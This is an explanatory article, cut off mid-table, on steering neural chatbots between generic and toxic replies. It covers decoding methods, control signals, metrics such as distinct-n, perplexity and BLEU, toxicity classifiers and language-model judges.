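# Steering Dialogue Systems Between Dull and Toxic Replies

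## What does it mean to steer a dialogue system?

A dialogue system, or chatbot, is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Some carry out tasks, such as checking a bank balance, and others only chat. For decades commercial systems had separate components, and programmers wrote rules for the component that determined the content and style of each reply. A neural dialogue system replaces these components with a single network trained on recorded conversations. Madotto (2021) points out in *Taming the Beast* that developers could add a rule to the older systems, but it is hard to change one trait of a large network, such as its style, without affecting the rest.

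Steering is the attempt to regain some of that control. A control signal is anything a developer gives to a model, or does to it, to set a chosen property of its replies. Examples include a fact to mention, a topic, a cheerful tone, a penalty on repetition, and a limit on insults. Developers want such signals because neural chatbots tend to give vague replies like "I don't know" and repeat themselves, and they are occasionally abusive. A signal that fixes one of these faults can make another worse.

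Neural dialogue systems date from the mid-2010s. *A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) trained a sequence-to-sequence network, which turns one string of words into another, on 62 million sentences from film subtitles. Asked about the purpose of emotions, it answered "i don't know". *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) trained a transformer, a network in which each word can draw directly on every word before it, on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) presented BlenderBot, which had up to 9.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The last stage of its training used conversations in which paid crowdworkers tried to show personality, knowledge and empathy. The largest model in *BlenderBot 3* (2022) had 175 billion parameters. In the same year, *Training language models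 to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) turned OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows written instructions, by training it on people's judgments of its output. Like InstructGPT, the assistants of 2026 are trained to follow instructions, and chat is only one of their many uses. It made up 8.4% of a sample of InstructGPT customers' prompts.

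### From message to reply

Take a user who writes "I ran my first marathon today". The model cuts the conversation so far into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A separate procedure, decoding, picks one. The chosen token joins the text, the model computes a fresh set of probabilities, and the cycle goes on until decoding picks a token that means "end of reply". The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a conversation $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens,

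$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply already on the page. DialoGPT joins all the earlier turns into one long text, so that anything in the conversation can affect the next token. Not every chatbot works like this. Retrieval systems, as Ni, Young and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems*, pick a ready-made human reply from a stored set. Such replies read well but sometimes have little to do with the conversation; dullness is more a fault of systems that generate.

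The probabilities come from likelihood training, which takes a real conversation up to some point and adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the reply that a person actually wrote. Training minimises $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. If the recorded reply began with "Congratulations" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.3, the penalty for the word is about 1.2; at 0.9 it would be about 0.1. The formula doesn't depend on whether the reply was interesting or kind, so training treats a bored "nice" or a sneer from a Reddit thread the same way as a warm answer. Vinyals and Le admitted at the outset that people talk to exchange information over the longer run, while the objective covers only the next step.

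Preference training brings in people's verdicts. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps. First the contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which is still likelihood training. Then the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to give each output a score $r$. The gap between two scores stands for the odds that a person would prefer one output, $y_w$, to the other, $y_l$:

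$$P(y_w \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of two points means about an 88% chance that the higher-scoring output is preferred. In the final step, reinforcement learning used repeated trial, scoring and adjustment to push the language model toward outputs with a high reward. A penalty for drifting away from the imitation-trained version kept the model from over-optimizing the score.

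Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. But preference training can also make replies vague. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this came from their labelling instructions, which told contractors to reward humility.

### Choosing the words

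Two systems with identical probabilities can still converse very differently, because decoding has to turn the probabilities into words. Suppose that after the marathon message the model gives "That" a probability of 0.5, "Congratulations" 0.3 and "Wow" 0.15, and spreads the last 0.05 evenly over fifty unlikely words. (The numbers are invented.)

Greedy choice always takes the most probable next word, here "That", so it can miss a more probable reply overall. If the likeliest word after "That" is "is", at 0.4, the pair has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, while "Congratulations" followed by an exclamation mark at 0.9 has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Beam search guards against this by keeping several partial replies, extending each of them, and retaining the most probable results. With a beam of two, it would find "Congratulations!".

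Sampling picks each word at random, in proportion to its probability. "Congratulations" then comes up three times in ten, and one of the fifty oddities comes up one time in twenty. If the odds stay the same for every word, a thirty-word reply will contain at least one oddity nearly four times in five. There are several ways to reduce this risk.

Temperature rescales the probabilities before a word is drawn. A temperature of 0.5 squares them and makes them add up to one again. "That" rises to about 0.69, "Congratulations" falls to 0.25, and the odd words fall almost to zero. A temperature above one flattens the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely words. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a threshold $p$. With $p$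 = 0.9, the example keeps its three sensible words. Unlike in top-k sampling, the number of words kept can vary. It may shrink to one when the model is nearly certain, and it grows when hundreds of words would fit.

Holtzman and colleagues compared these methods on GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, by having it continue passages of web text. Beam search repeated itself, in one case writing the name of a Mexican university over and over. Unrestricted sampling drifted into nonsense about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". Nucleus sampling did best on a measure that combined quality and diversity.

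That result concerns long passages, and chat may be different. Roller and colleagues got good conversations out of beam search by forbidding the model to end a reply before 20 tokens. They had each version of BlenderBot talk to itself, then asked people which version they would rather talk to. The version with the 20-token minimum beat the one without a minimum by 83% to 17%, while a minimum of five tokens made no significant difference. *BlenderBot 3* later used beam search with the same 20-token minimum for the final replies of its small model, and a variant of nucleus sampling for the larger ones. Which decoding method is best seems to depend partly on what else the developer has added to the system.

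### Four kinds of bad reply

A good answer to the marathon runner might be "Congratulations! How did the last few miles feel?" Here are four worse ones.

| Kind of reply | Sample |
|---|---|
| Generic | "That's nice." |
| Repetitive | "That's great, so great, it's great that it went great." |
| Toxic | "Big deal, slowpoke. You probably walked half of it." |
| Unsafe without being toxic | "Well done! If your chest hurts, just sleep it off." |

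A generic reply fits almost any message, so it says little about the one it answers. "That's nice" could be a response to news of a marathon or a new sofa. Repetition is the reuse of words, sentences or conversational moves, and it can happen within one reply or across several. If a user mentions running a marathon, then their blisters, then the flight home, and the bot answers each time with "That's great! Do you have any hobbies?", it is repeating itself even though no single reply looks broken. A bot may also give the same answers to every user.

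Toxic content is insulting, hateful or threatening language, or agreement with it. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Perspective is a toxicity classifier, a separate model that scores how offensive a text is, and its definition suits comments that are offensive by themselves. But suppose the runner adds that slow people are worthless, and the bot answers "I totally agree". *Just Say No* (2021) treats siding with an offensive statement like this as one way a chatbot can become offensive. The bot's answer is also about as generic as a reply can be, so a dull reply can still be toxic.

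Unsafe replies include more than toxic ones. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) distinguish three kinds of unsafe system: one that starts the abuse, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did in 2016 before the company shut it down; one that goes along with a user's abuse; and one that gives bad advice where health or life is at stake. For the third, they cite a test exchange that an insult filter would not flag. A person on the opioid OxyContin asked Apple's Siri how many drinks were all right that evening. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and the person concluded that drinking until ten was fine.

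*On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduces a dataset of about 11,000 message-reply pairs to study such cases. Every unsafe reply in it looks harmless without the message before it. Existing detection tools, including Perspective, did badly on the dataset. A low toxicity score is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a chatbot than for a comment section.

### Where control can enter

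Say a developer wants something livelier than "That's nice". There are five places to intervene.

1. The text given to the model. The developer can put an instruction ahead of the runner's message ("ask about a detail"), a description of the bot's character, or facts about marathons for the reply to rest on, which is known as grounding. The network itself stays as it was.
2. Control tokens learned in training. Software labels every training reply, for instance as specific or generic, and the model learns to predict replies from the conversation and the label together. At use the developer sets the label by hand. In symbols the model learns $p(y \mid x, z)$, with $z$ as the label, in place of $p(y \mid x)$.
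3. The choice of words. Weighted decoding adds a bonus or a penalty to candidate words while the reply takes shape, say a bonus for rare words. Minimum lengths belong here too, as do bans on repeating any three-token sequence.
4. The training objective. Negative training lowers the probability of replies that somebody has marked as bad, and preference training raises the probability of replies that people like.
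5. The internal activations. Between input and output a network computes long lists of numbers, its activations. Activation steering adds a chosen direction to them while the model writes, again without altering the parameters.

Control tokens and new objectives require training. The other three work on a finished model, and the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) gives this as a main reason for studying them, since they need no retraining and suit models of any size. Another survey, *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024), notes that interventions in decoding often rely on a classifier or reward model to score the text as it is generated, so such a control can be no better than the classifier or reward model it uses.

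Each place also has its typical failures. In a 2019 study, Abigail See and three colleagues compared control tokens with weighted decoding on one chatbot. Control tokens usually produced well-formed sentences, but they could not teach the bot to avoid severe repetition, because the human training data contained hardly any examples of it to label. Weighted decoding needed no examples, but it produced strings of related words such as "drinks, espresso, latte, tea" when the weight was too high.

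Developers can also clean the data before training or screen replies afterwards. Zhang and colleagues cleaned DialoGPT's training data by removing replies that matched a list of offensive phrases, along with the blandest replies, in which 90% of the three-word sequences had appeared more than a thousand times. They still withheld the code for generating replies because of "occasional toxic outputs".

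### Controls that run both ways

A control that can lower toxicity can usually raise it. In weighted decoding, changing the sign of the penalty on insulting words turns it into a bonus. A model that has learned to associate the label "rude" with rude replies, so that developers can switch rudeness off, will also produce such replies when given that label.

InstructGPT is the clearest case. Ouyang and colleagues gave it and GPT-3 the openings of texts, many of them already nasty, and scored the continuations for toxicity with Perspective. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Training had made it better at following instructions, whether they called for respectful or toxic text. The team had told its contractors to put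 helpfulness first during training and left refusals for later work, so these results come from a model that had not yet been trained to refuse.

Variety and safety have no fixed relation. A higher temperature makes unusual words more likely, whether they are charming or abusive. Yet variety and safety can improve together. Roller and colleagues ran a safety classifier over replies from their smallest model. When the model had been trained only on Reddit, the classifier flagged 17.8% of its replies to Reddit conversations, close to the 18.5% it flagged among human replies. After the model was trained further on crowdworkers' conversations, which were meant to make it more engaging, the classifier flagged 9.5%. On a politer set of conversations, the share fell from 12.1% to 1.6%. These drops probably happened because the crowdworkers were told to avoid toxic language, rather than because engaging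 talk is safe in itself.

A model can also produce replies that are low in toxicity but poor in quality. In a toxicity test by Ouyang and colleagues, human raters found the model trained only on demonstrations the least toxic of all those tested. But they also liked its outputs least and thought they followed worst from the preceding text. The team suggested this might be because many of the outputs were very short or broken.

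## How are dullness, relevance, fluency and toxicity measured?

A system can score low on toxicity and still give poor replies, and other measures are just as easy to misread on their own. Measures of dullness are the simplest, because a computer can count words without understanding them.

### Counting words and replies

Suppose a chatbot answers five different messages. Three times it replies "i don't know", once "i like red wine" and once "do you ski".

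He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, proposed a crude measure of this fault called max-ratio, which is the number of copies of the most frequent reply divided by the total number of replies, here 3/5 or 0.6. They trained a sequence-to-sequence chatbot on Switchboard, a collection of transcribed phone calls, and its max-ratio was 37.4%, compared with 10% for the human replies in the same test data. The sensible target is therefore the human figure rather than zero. On film subtitles, the chatbot's max-ratio was 20%, more than forty times the human figure of 0.47%. Max-ratio counts only exact copies, so a bot that always says "i don't know" could halve its score by alternating with "i do not know".

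Distinct-n looks inside the replies. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, so "i like red wine" contains three bigrams: "i like", "like red" and "red wine". Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, introduced the idea, which now usually takes this form:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}.$$

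The five replies contain 11 bigrams. "i don't" and "don't know" occur three times each and five others occur once, so there are seven different bigrams and distinct-2 is 7/11, or about 0.64. Two papers can report different distinct-2 scores for identical replies if they divide by different totals. Li and colleagues divided by the total number of words, which is 16 here and would give 7/16, or about 0.44.

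Distinct-n also ignores how often each n-gram occurs. Imagine a text in which word A and word B each appear fifty times, and another in which A appears once and B 99 times. Both get a distinct-1 of 0.02, as Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, point out. They proposed n-gram entropy, which measures how evenly the n-grams are spread:

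$$\text{Ent-}n = -\sum_{g} r(g)\,\log r(g),$$

where $r(g)$ is the share of all n-grams that are $g$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the even text scores 0.69 nats while the lopsided one scores 0.06. In the five replies, two bigrams have a share of 3/11 and five have a share of 1/11:

$$-2\cdot\tfrac{3}{11}\ln\tfrac{3}{11} - 5\cdot\tfrac{1}{11}\ln\tfrac{1}{11} \approx 1.80 \text{ nats}.$$

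If we replace every word in the five replies with a random word from a large dictionary, the first reply might become "gravel seldom oboe". Almost certainly, no reply or bigram will occur twice, so max-ratio drops to 0.2, distinct-2 rises to 1, and the entropy rises to $\ln 11$, about 2.40 nats. These are the best possible scores for five replies of these lengths, even though none of the replies answers the user.

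Grammatical replies, too, can score high on the counts without being informative. Zhang, Galley and colleagues give examples of varied but uninformative replies, including "I haven't the foggiest", "I couldn't tell you", "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue". Together these four have a distinct-2 of 10/11.

The choice of count can also change which method looks better. On film subtitles, He and Glass compared two ways to reduce dullness, negative training and a decoding penalty on replies that are likely whatever the message. The decoding penalty did better on trigram entropy (9.08 against 8.13, higher is better), but negative training did better on max-ratio (0.6% against 3.6%, lower is better).

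For repetition inside a single reply, *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) uses

$$\text{rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams in the text}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams in the text}}.$$

Rep-n is one minus distinct-n, computed within one text. All five replies above score zero, no matter how often the bot says "i don't know". The repetitive answer to the marathon runner, "That's great, so great, it's great that it went great", has seven different words out of ten, so its rep-1 is 0.3, but its nine bigrams are all different, so its rep-2 is zero. Rep-4 is good at detecting phrases that loop, but it would also be zero for this reply, so the choice of $n$ matters. None of these counts would detect a bot that makes the same conversational move every turn in new words.

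Distinct-n also gives longer replies lower scores, because each extra word adds to the bottom of the fraction but adds to the top only if it is new. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) recount in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* that psychologists met this problem decades ago, when they used the same fraction to study children's speech and children who said more scored lower. A chatbot developer can therefore raise the score by making replies shorter.

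Their correction, Expectation-Adjusted Distinct (EAD), divides the number of different words $N$ by the number that would turn up in $C$ random draws from a vocabulary of $V$ words:

$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}.$$

If the vocabulary and the text each have 30,522 words, the expected number of different words in the text is about 19,300, because many draws repeat an earlier word. EAD divides by that smaller number, so it penalises the long text less.

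To test EAD, Liu, Sabour and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate the variety of replies from ten chatbot training methods. They then computed Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). EAD raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.42 to 0.62 on everyday dialogues, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on film subtitles. With only ten methods, these figures could change considerably if one or two methods swapped ranks. The team also found that EAD still fell for longer texts from Twitter, so *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) is too generous in describing it as independent of length.

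### Perplexity and fluency

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a reply of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 0.1, its perplexity is 10, the same as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. The lowest possible perplexity is 1.

Researchers use perplexity in two ways. They can compute it on human replies to measure how well the chatbot predicts what people write, in which case lower is better. They can also compute it on the chatbot's own replies to gauge fluency, but then lower is better only up to a point. Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase repeats, the model gives it a higher probability of repeating again, so text stuck in a loop has very low perplexity. They argue that generated text should have a perplexity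 close to that of human text, which is higher than that of looping text and lower than that of random words.

The evidence for the first use comes from Google's chatbot Meena. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) had people rate conversations with many versions of Meena. Versions with lower perplexity, meaning they predicted human replies better, also got better ratings, and perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in ratings between versions. This relationship is strong, but it was found among versions of a single chatbot.

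Perplexity can miss the effects of other changes to a dialogue system. In He and Glass's Switchboard experiment, negative training cut the max-ratio from 37.4% to 12.4%, while perplexity on human replies barely changed, from 42.81 to 42.84. Meena's rating rose from 72% to 79% when the team tuned its decoding and added a filter. Neither of those two changes affects how well the network predicts human text, so perplexity could not have reflected the improvement.

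### Comparing a reply with what a person said

A reply can be varied and fluent and still have nothing to do with the message. For years the usual automatic test of relevance was BLEU, which researchers borrowed from machine translation. It compares the chatbot's reply with a reference, normally the reply that a person really gave:

$$\text{BLEU-}N = b \cdot \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log P_n\Big).$$

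Here $P_n$ is the share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and $b$ is a penalty for replies that are too short. The method makes sense for translation because two good translations of a sentence tend to share words, but two good replies may share none. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down and asks for something active. The chatbot's reply, which agrees and mentions that a film about Turing is out, gets a BLEU score of zero.

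To see how much this matters, the team asked 25 volunteers to rate replies from 1 to 5, then excluded two volunteers whose ratings agreed poorly with the others'. The volunteers saw five replies to each of 20 Twitter conversations and 20 technical-support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each measure and the human ratings. The measure in the third row represents each word as a list of numbers, averages the lists within each of the two replies, and compares the averages.

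| Measure | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Average of word meanings | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

On Ubuntu, none of the automatic metrics has a correlation with human ratings that differs reliably from zero. On Twitter, BLEU-2's correlation partly reflects punctuation and common words such as "the", since removing them lowered it from 0.36 to 0.20. BLEU scores also dropped when the reply and the reference differed a lot in length, but human ratings did not change significantly.

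The study is small and used one reference for each conversation. Using several references helps somewhat, but someone has to collect them. Zhang, Galley and colleagues suspect that scoring replies by their overlap with a reference favours bland ones, because a bland reply is moderately close to almost anything a person might have said. If so, making a chatbot more specific may lower its "relevance" score.

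### Asking people

Adiwardana and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether each of Meena's replies made sense in the conversation and, if it did, whether it was specific to that conversation. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" is sensible but not specific, while a remark about Roger Federer is both. A reply that makes no sense counts as not specific. The Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

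Raters judge specificity as well as sensibleness because dull replies can score well on sensibleness alone. GenericBot, a trivial program, answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok", yet raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% of DialoGPT's. GenericBot scored zero on specificity and DialoGPT scored 39%, so averaging the two measures correctly ranked DialoGPT higher, at 51% to GenericBot's 35%.

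People scored 86% on SSA in free conversation. SSA averages the share of replies that make sense and the share that are specific. Since 97% of people's replies made sense, only about 75% must have been specific. As with max-ratio, the human score allows for occasional generic replies such as "ok".

The team collected ratings in two settings. In the first, every chatbot replied to the same 1,477 short conversations, which makes the comparison fair, but the results depend on the conversations chosen. In the second, people chatted freely with a chatbot for at least 14 turns and rated its replies as they went.

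How far can such ratings be trusted? Five people judged each reply to the fixed conversations. On sensibleness they agreed 76% of the time and on specificity 66%. But some of that agreement would happen by luck, so researchers often report Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}.$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The values were 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity, so individual judgments are unreliable, especially about whether a reply is generic. Averages over thousands of replies are much more reliable, provided the raters' mistakes are not all in the same direction.

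Human ratings also miss variety when raters see only one reply from each model. He and Glass note this limit in their own study, where people compared single replies from two models. A rater may find "I don't know" a good answer the first time, but can't tell from one reply whether the model keeps repeating it.

Large gains on automatic measures may also look small to people. On Reddit conversations, the best system from Zhang, Galley and colleagues had a distinct-2 of 0.220, against 0.127 for an earlier method. Judges comparing the two systems' replies picked the new system's as more informative 51.6% of the time, a statistically reliable difference but one that a user would hardly notice.

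### What toxicity classifiers miss

The Perspective classifier gives each text a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that a reader would find it toxic. Researchers usually report the average score over many replies, or the share of replies that score above some threshold. The average can be fairly low even when some replies score very high. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small open models on harmless instructions and then asked them for hate speech. One model's answers averaged around 0.3, but some scored about 0.9.

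Simple tools such as word lists struggle to catch insults that contain no swear words. *Just Say No* introduced ToxiChat, a set of 2,000 Reddit threads with added replies from DialoGPT and GPT-3. Crowdworkers marked which comments and replies were offensive. Only 3.35% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained anything from a list of 378 bad words and phrases, compared with 66.47% of the offensive comments by Reddit users. Filtering DialoGPT's training data with a phrase list seems to have removed the swearing but left many of the insults.

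Context makes offensive replies harder still to detect, since "I totally agree" is offensive only after certain messages. The same work trained classifiers on ToxiChat and scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the offensive comments and raises few false alarms. A classifier given each comment alone scored 0.61, while one given the whole thread scored 0.69. The second had also been trained on Reddit conversations beforehand, so context may not account for the whole difference.

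Classifiers also make the opposite mistake and flag harmless text. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, a user asked a model for a cruel message about Asian students, and the model refused and called the user xenophobic. Perspective gave this refusal a score of 0.548, close to the 0.571 it gave an anonymous death threat that the same model wrote on request. A threshold of 0.5 would flag both replies, and a threshold of 0.6 would flag neither. Classifiers may also flag harmless text in some dialects.

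An intervention can lower the toxicity score by damaging a model so badly that it writes gibberish, which may contain nothing offensive. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by dividing the perplexity of the altered model's text by that of the original's, and accepts results only if the ratio is between 0.01 and 1.5. The upper limit screens out incoherent text. The lower limit is meant to exclude repetitive or collapsed text, but it looks too loose. Perplexity can't go below 1, so if the original model's text had a perplexity of 30, the ratio could never fall below about 0.03, and even text that repeated the same phrase endlessly would pass.

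Measuring toxicity depends on judging what counts as offensive, and people don't agree on that. Five crowdworkers labelled each ToxiChat thread. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.42 for offensiveness and 0.22 for stance, meaning whether a comment agrees with an earlier one, disagrees or is neutral. Alpha was low for stance even though pairs of workers gave the same label 85.1% of the time, because most comments are neutral toward most others. The two numbers imply that workers would have agreed about 81% of the time by chance.

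Agreement was lower on the chatbots' replies than on human comments (0.32 versus 0.45 for offensiveness). The researchers attribute this to incoherent replies. That explanation is reasonable, since workers judged about a quarter of DialoGPT's replies implausible in context, and it is hard to tell whether an incoherent reply is offensive.

Pooling the labels helps. The team called a comment offensive if at least two of the five workers did, and compared the result with one colleague's careful labels on 40 threads. The F1 was 0.91 for offensiveness and 0.94 for stance. That is a good result on a small sample, but the "two of five" rule is a choice, and a stricter rule would have counted fewer of the same chatbot replies as offensive.

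### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers now often use another language model to rate replies. The model can read the whole conversation and follow a written scoring guide. Saadatinia and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini score toxicity and fluency together, because a low toxicity score alone could mean either a safer reply or a ruined one. The two scores together showed that an older steering method made its largest cuts in toxicity only where fluency dropped sharply.

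Judges can agree well with people on a narrow question. Fraser and colleagues tested their models with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests that comes with its own judge. The judge is a small Mistral model trained on 2,640 hand-labelled examples to decide whether a chatbot fulfilled or refused a request. Its agreement with human labels was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does. This is far above the 0.42 for offensiveness on ToxiChat, but the comparison is uneven because a refusal is usually easier to recognise than an offensive remark.

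A refusal judge is also a poor measure of harm. When asked for insults to use on a relative at dinner, one model rambled about the economy instead. The judge counted this as fulfilling the request, and Perspective gave it a toxicity score of 0.04.

An agreement figure doesn't show whether a judge's errors are biased in one direction. Random errors only add noise, but a judge may consistently favor longer answers, the first of two answers, or text that resembles its own. Swapping the order of the answers exposes a bias toward the first. Detecting the other biases requires human checks on the replies under test, since a judge's performance on an older benchmark may not carry over. Fraser and colleagues note that different judges can also reach different verdicts on the same text.

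Safety measurements can vary by chance even when the judge makes no errors. Fraser and colleagues repeated the same further training, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests that the resulting models fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. They also found that one model scolded a user for a racist request on one run and fulfilled the request on another. A gap of five percentage points between two chatbots that were each tested once may therefore be due to chance.

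### Measuring several things at once

Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues (2023), in *Learn What NOT to Learn*, write the goal of making a chatbot less toxic as a pair of conditions:

$$f_{\text{tox}}(G^{o}) \ll f_{\text{tox}}(G^{\beta}), \qquad f_{\text{ppl}}(G^{o}) \approx f_{\text{ppl}}(G^{\beta}),$$

where $G^{\beta}$ stands for the original model's replies and $G^{o}$ for those of the altered one. Toxicity should fall a long way while perplexity stays about the same. The second condition rules out gibberish. Yet a bot that gave every user the same pleasant sentence could meet both conditions, which is why the team also wants replies to stay relevant, diverse and engaging. Fraser and colleagues make a similar point about safety benchmarks: a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

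A minimal evaluation needs enough measures that no such bot can pass them all.

| Property | Measure | A bot it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Variety across replies | Max-ratio, with distinct-2 or entropy at similar reply lengths | Says "I don't know" to everyone |
| Repetition within a reply | Rep-n for both single words and longer phrases | Gets stuck on a phrase |
| Relevance | People, or a judge checked against people, rate whether replies are sensible and specific | Answers with random words |
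| Fluency | Perplexity close to that of human replies, and a person reading a sample | Writes gibberish |
| Toxicity | Ratings made with the preceding message in view, with the worst replies as well as the average | Politely agrees with a bigot |
| Refusals | Share of harmless requests that it declines | Declines everything |

Researchers should run all of these measures several times on the same conversations, with the same decoding settings, and include human replies for comparison. Counting the replies that pass every test also helps. Suppose half of one chatbot's replies are specific but insulting, and the other half are harmless but generic. Half of a second chatbot's replies are both specific and harmless, and the rest are neither. Both chatbots score 50% for specificity and 50% for harmlessness, but none of the first chatbot's replies are both specific and harmless.

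## Why do dialogue models give generic and repetitive replies?

Suppose a thousand people answer the message "I ran my first marathon today". Fifty of them write "That's great!" The other 950 say something specific about the race, and no two use the same words. A model that learned these replies perfectly would give "That's great!" a probability of 5% and each of the others 0.1%. The vague reply is the most probable one because the specific replies split their probability among many wordings. The same few vague replies suit almost any message, so a chatbot that looks for the most probable reply will tend to be dull and repetitive, however well it has learned.

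Li and colleagues found this pattern in a sequence-to-sequence model trained on 20 million exchanges from film subtitles. When they asked its name, the model assigned "I don't know" an average probability of about 0.40 per token, against 0.21 for "My name is Robert." Only 0.45% of the subtitle sentences contain "I don't know", yet that phrase, "Oh my god" and two other stock phrases made up 32% of the standard model's replies in a test on film scripts.

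A model trained on Twitter conversations gave duller replies to harder messages. It answered "How are you doing?" with "I'm good, thanks", but it answered a remark about the music at someone's parents' wedding with "I have no idea what you're talking about". The model had probably learned little about such messages, so its probabilities reflected what people say in general.

A less thorough search also made the replies more varied. On Twitter, greedy choice had a distinct-2 (the measure of varied word pairs) of 0.148, compared with 0.107 for beam search with 200 partial replies. If poor searching caused dullness, beam search should have scored higher. Greedy choice probably produced more variety because it sometimes missed the most probable reply.

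### Subtracting what would be likely anyway

"That's great!" is likely after the marathon message, but it is likely after thousands of other messages too. Li and colleagues proposed to subtract this general likelihood when choosing a reply $y$ to a message $x$:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(y).$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability of the reply when the model has seen no message, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When $\lambda$ is 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the message and the reply, which is the logarithm of $p(y \mid x)/p(y)$. This ratio is how many times more likely the reply becomes when the model sees the message.

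Take three candidate replies to the marathon runner, with invented log-probabilities.

| Reply | $\log p(y \mid x)$ | $\log p(y)$ | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That's great!" | −2 | −3 | **−2** | −0.5 | 1 |
| "How did the last few miles feel?" | −4 | −12 | −4 | **2** | 8 |
| "Marathon the of seven ran." | −14 | −25 | −14 | −1.5 | **11** |

With no penalty, the vague reply scores highest. The specific question overtakes it once $\lambda$ passes about 0.22, because it is rare in general but fairly likely as a response to this message. Above about 0.77, the gibberish scores highest. It is a very unlikely reply, but its one relevant word makes it about 60,000 times more likely with the message than without it.

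Li and colleagues reasoned that a $\lambda$ below 1 should keep out ungrammatical replies. In practice it didn't, so they tried two fixes. One applies the penalty only to the first few words of a reply, because those words largely determine the rest and the ungrammatical stretches tended to come later, especially in long sentences.

The other repair turns the question around. By Bayes' rule, $\log p(y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x) - \log p(x \mid y)$. Substituting this into the score and dropping $\log p(x)$, which is the same for every candidate, gives

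$$\text{score}(y) = (1-\lambda)\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \log p(x \mid y).$$

The last term measures how well one could guess the message from the reply. "How did the last few miles feel?" suggests a race, while "That's great!" could follow almost anything. A second model, trained with messages and replies swapped, computes this term, but only for complete replies. The team therefore used ordinary beam search to generate a long list of candidates and then reranked them. The candidates are mostly grammatical, so the top-ranked one usually is too.

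| Data | Method | BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Beam search | 4.31 | 0.107 |
| Twitter | Penalty on early words | 4.86 | 0.175 |
| Twitter | Reranking | 5.22 | 0.270 |
| Film scripts | Beam search | 1.28 | 0.014 |
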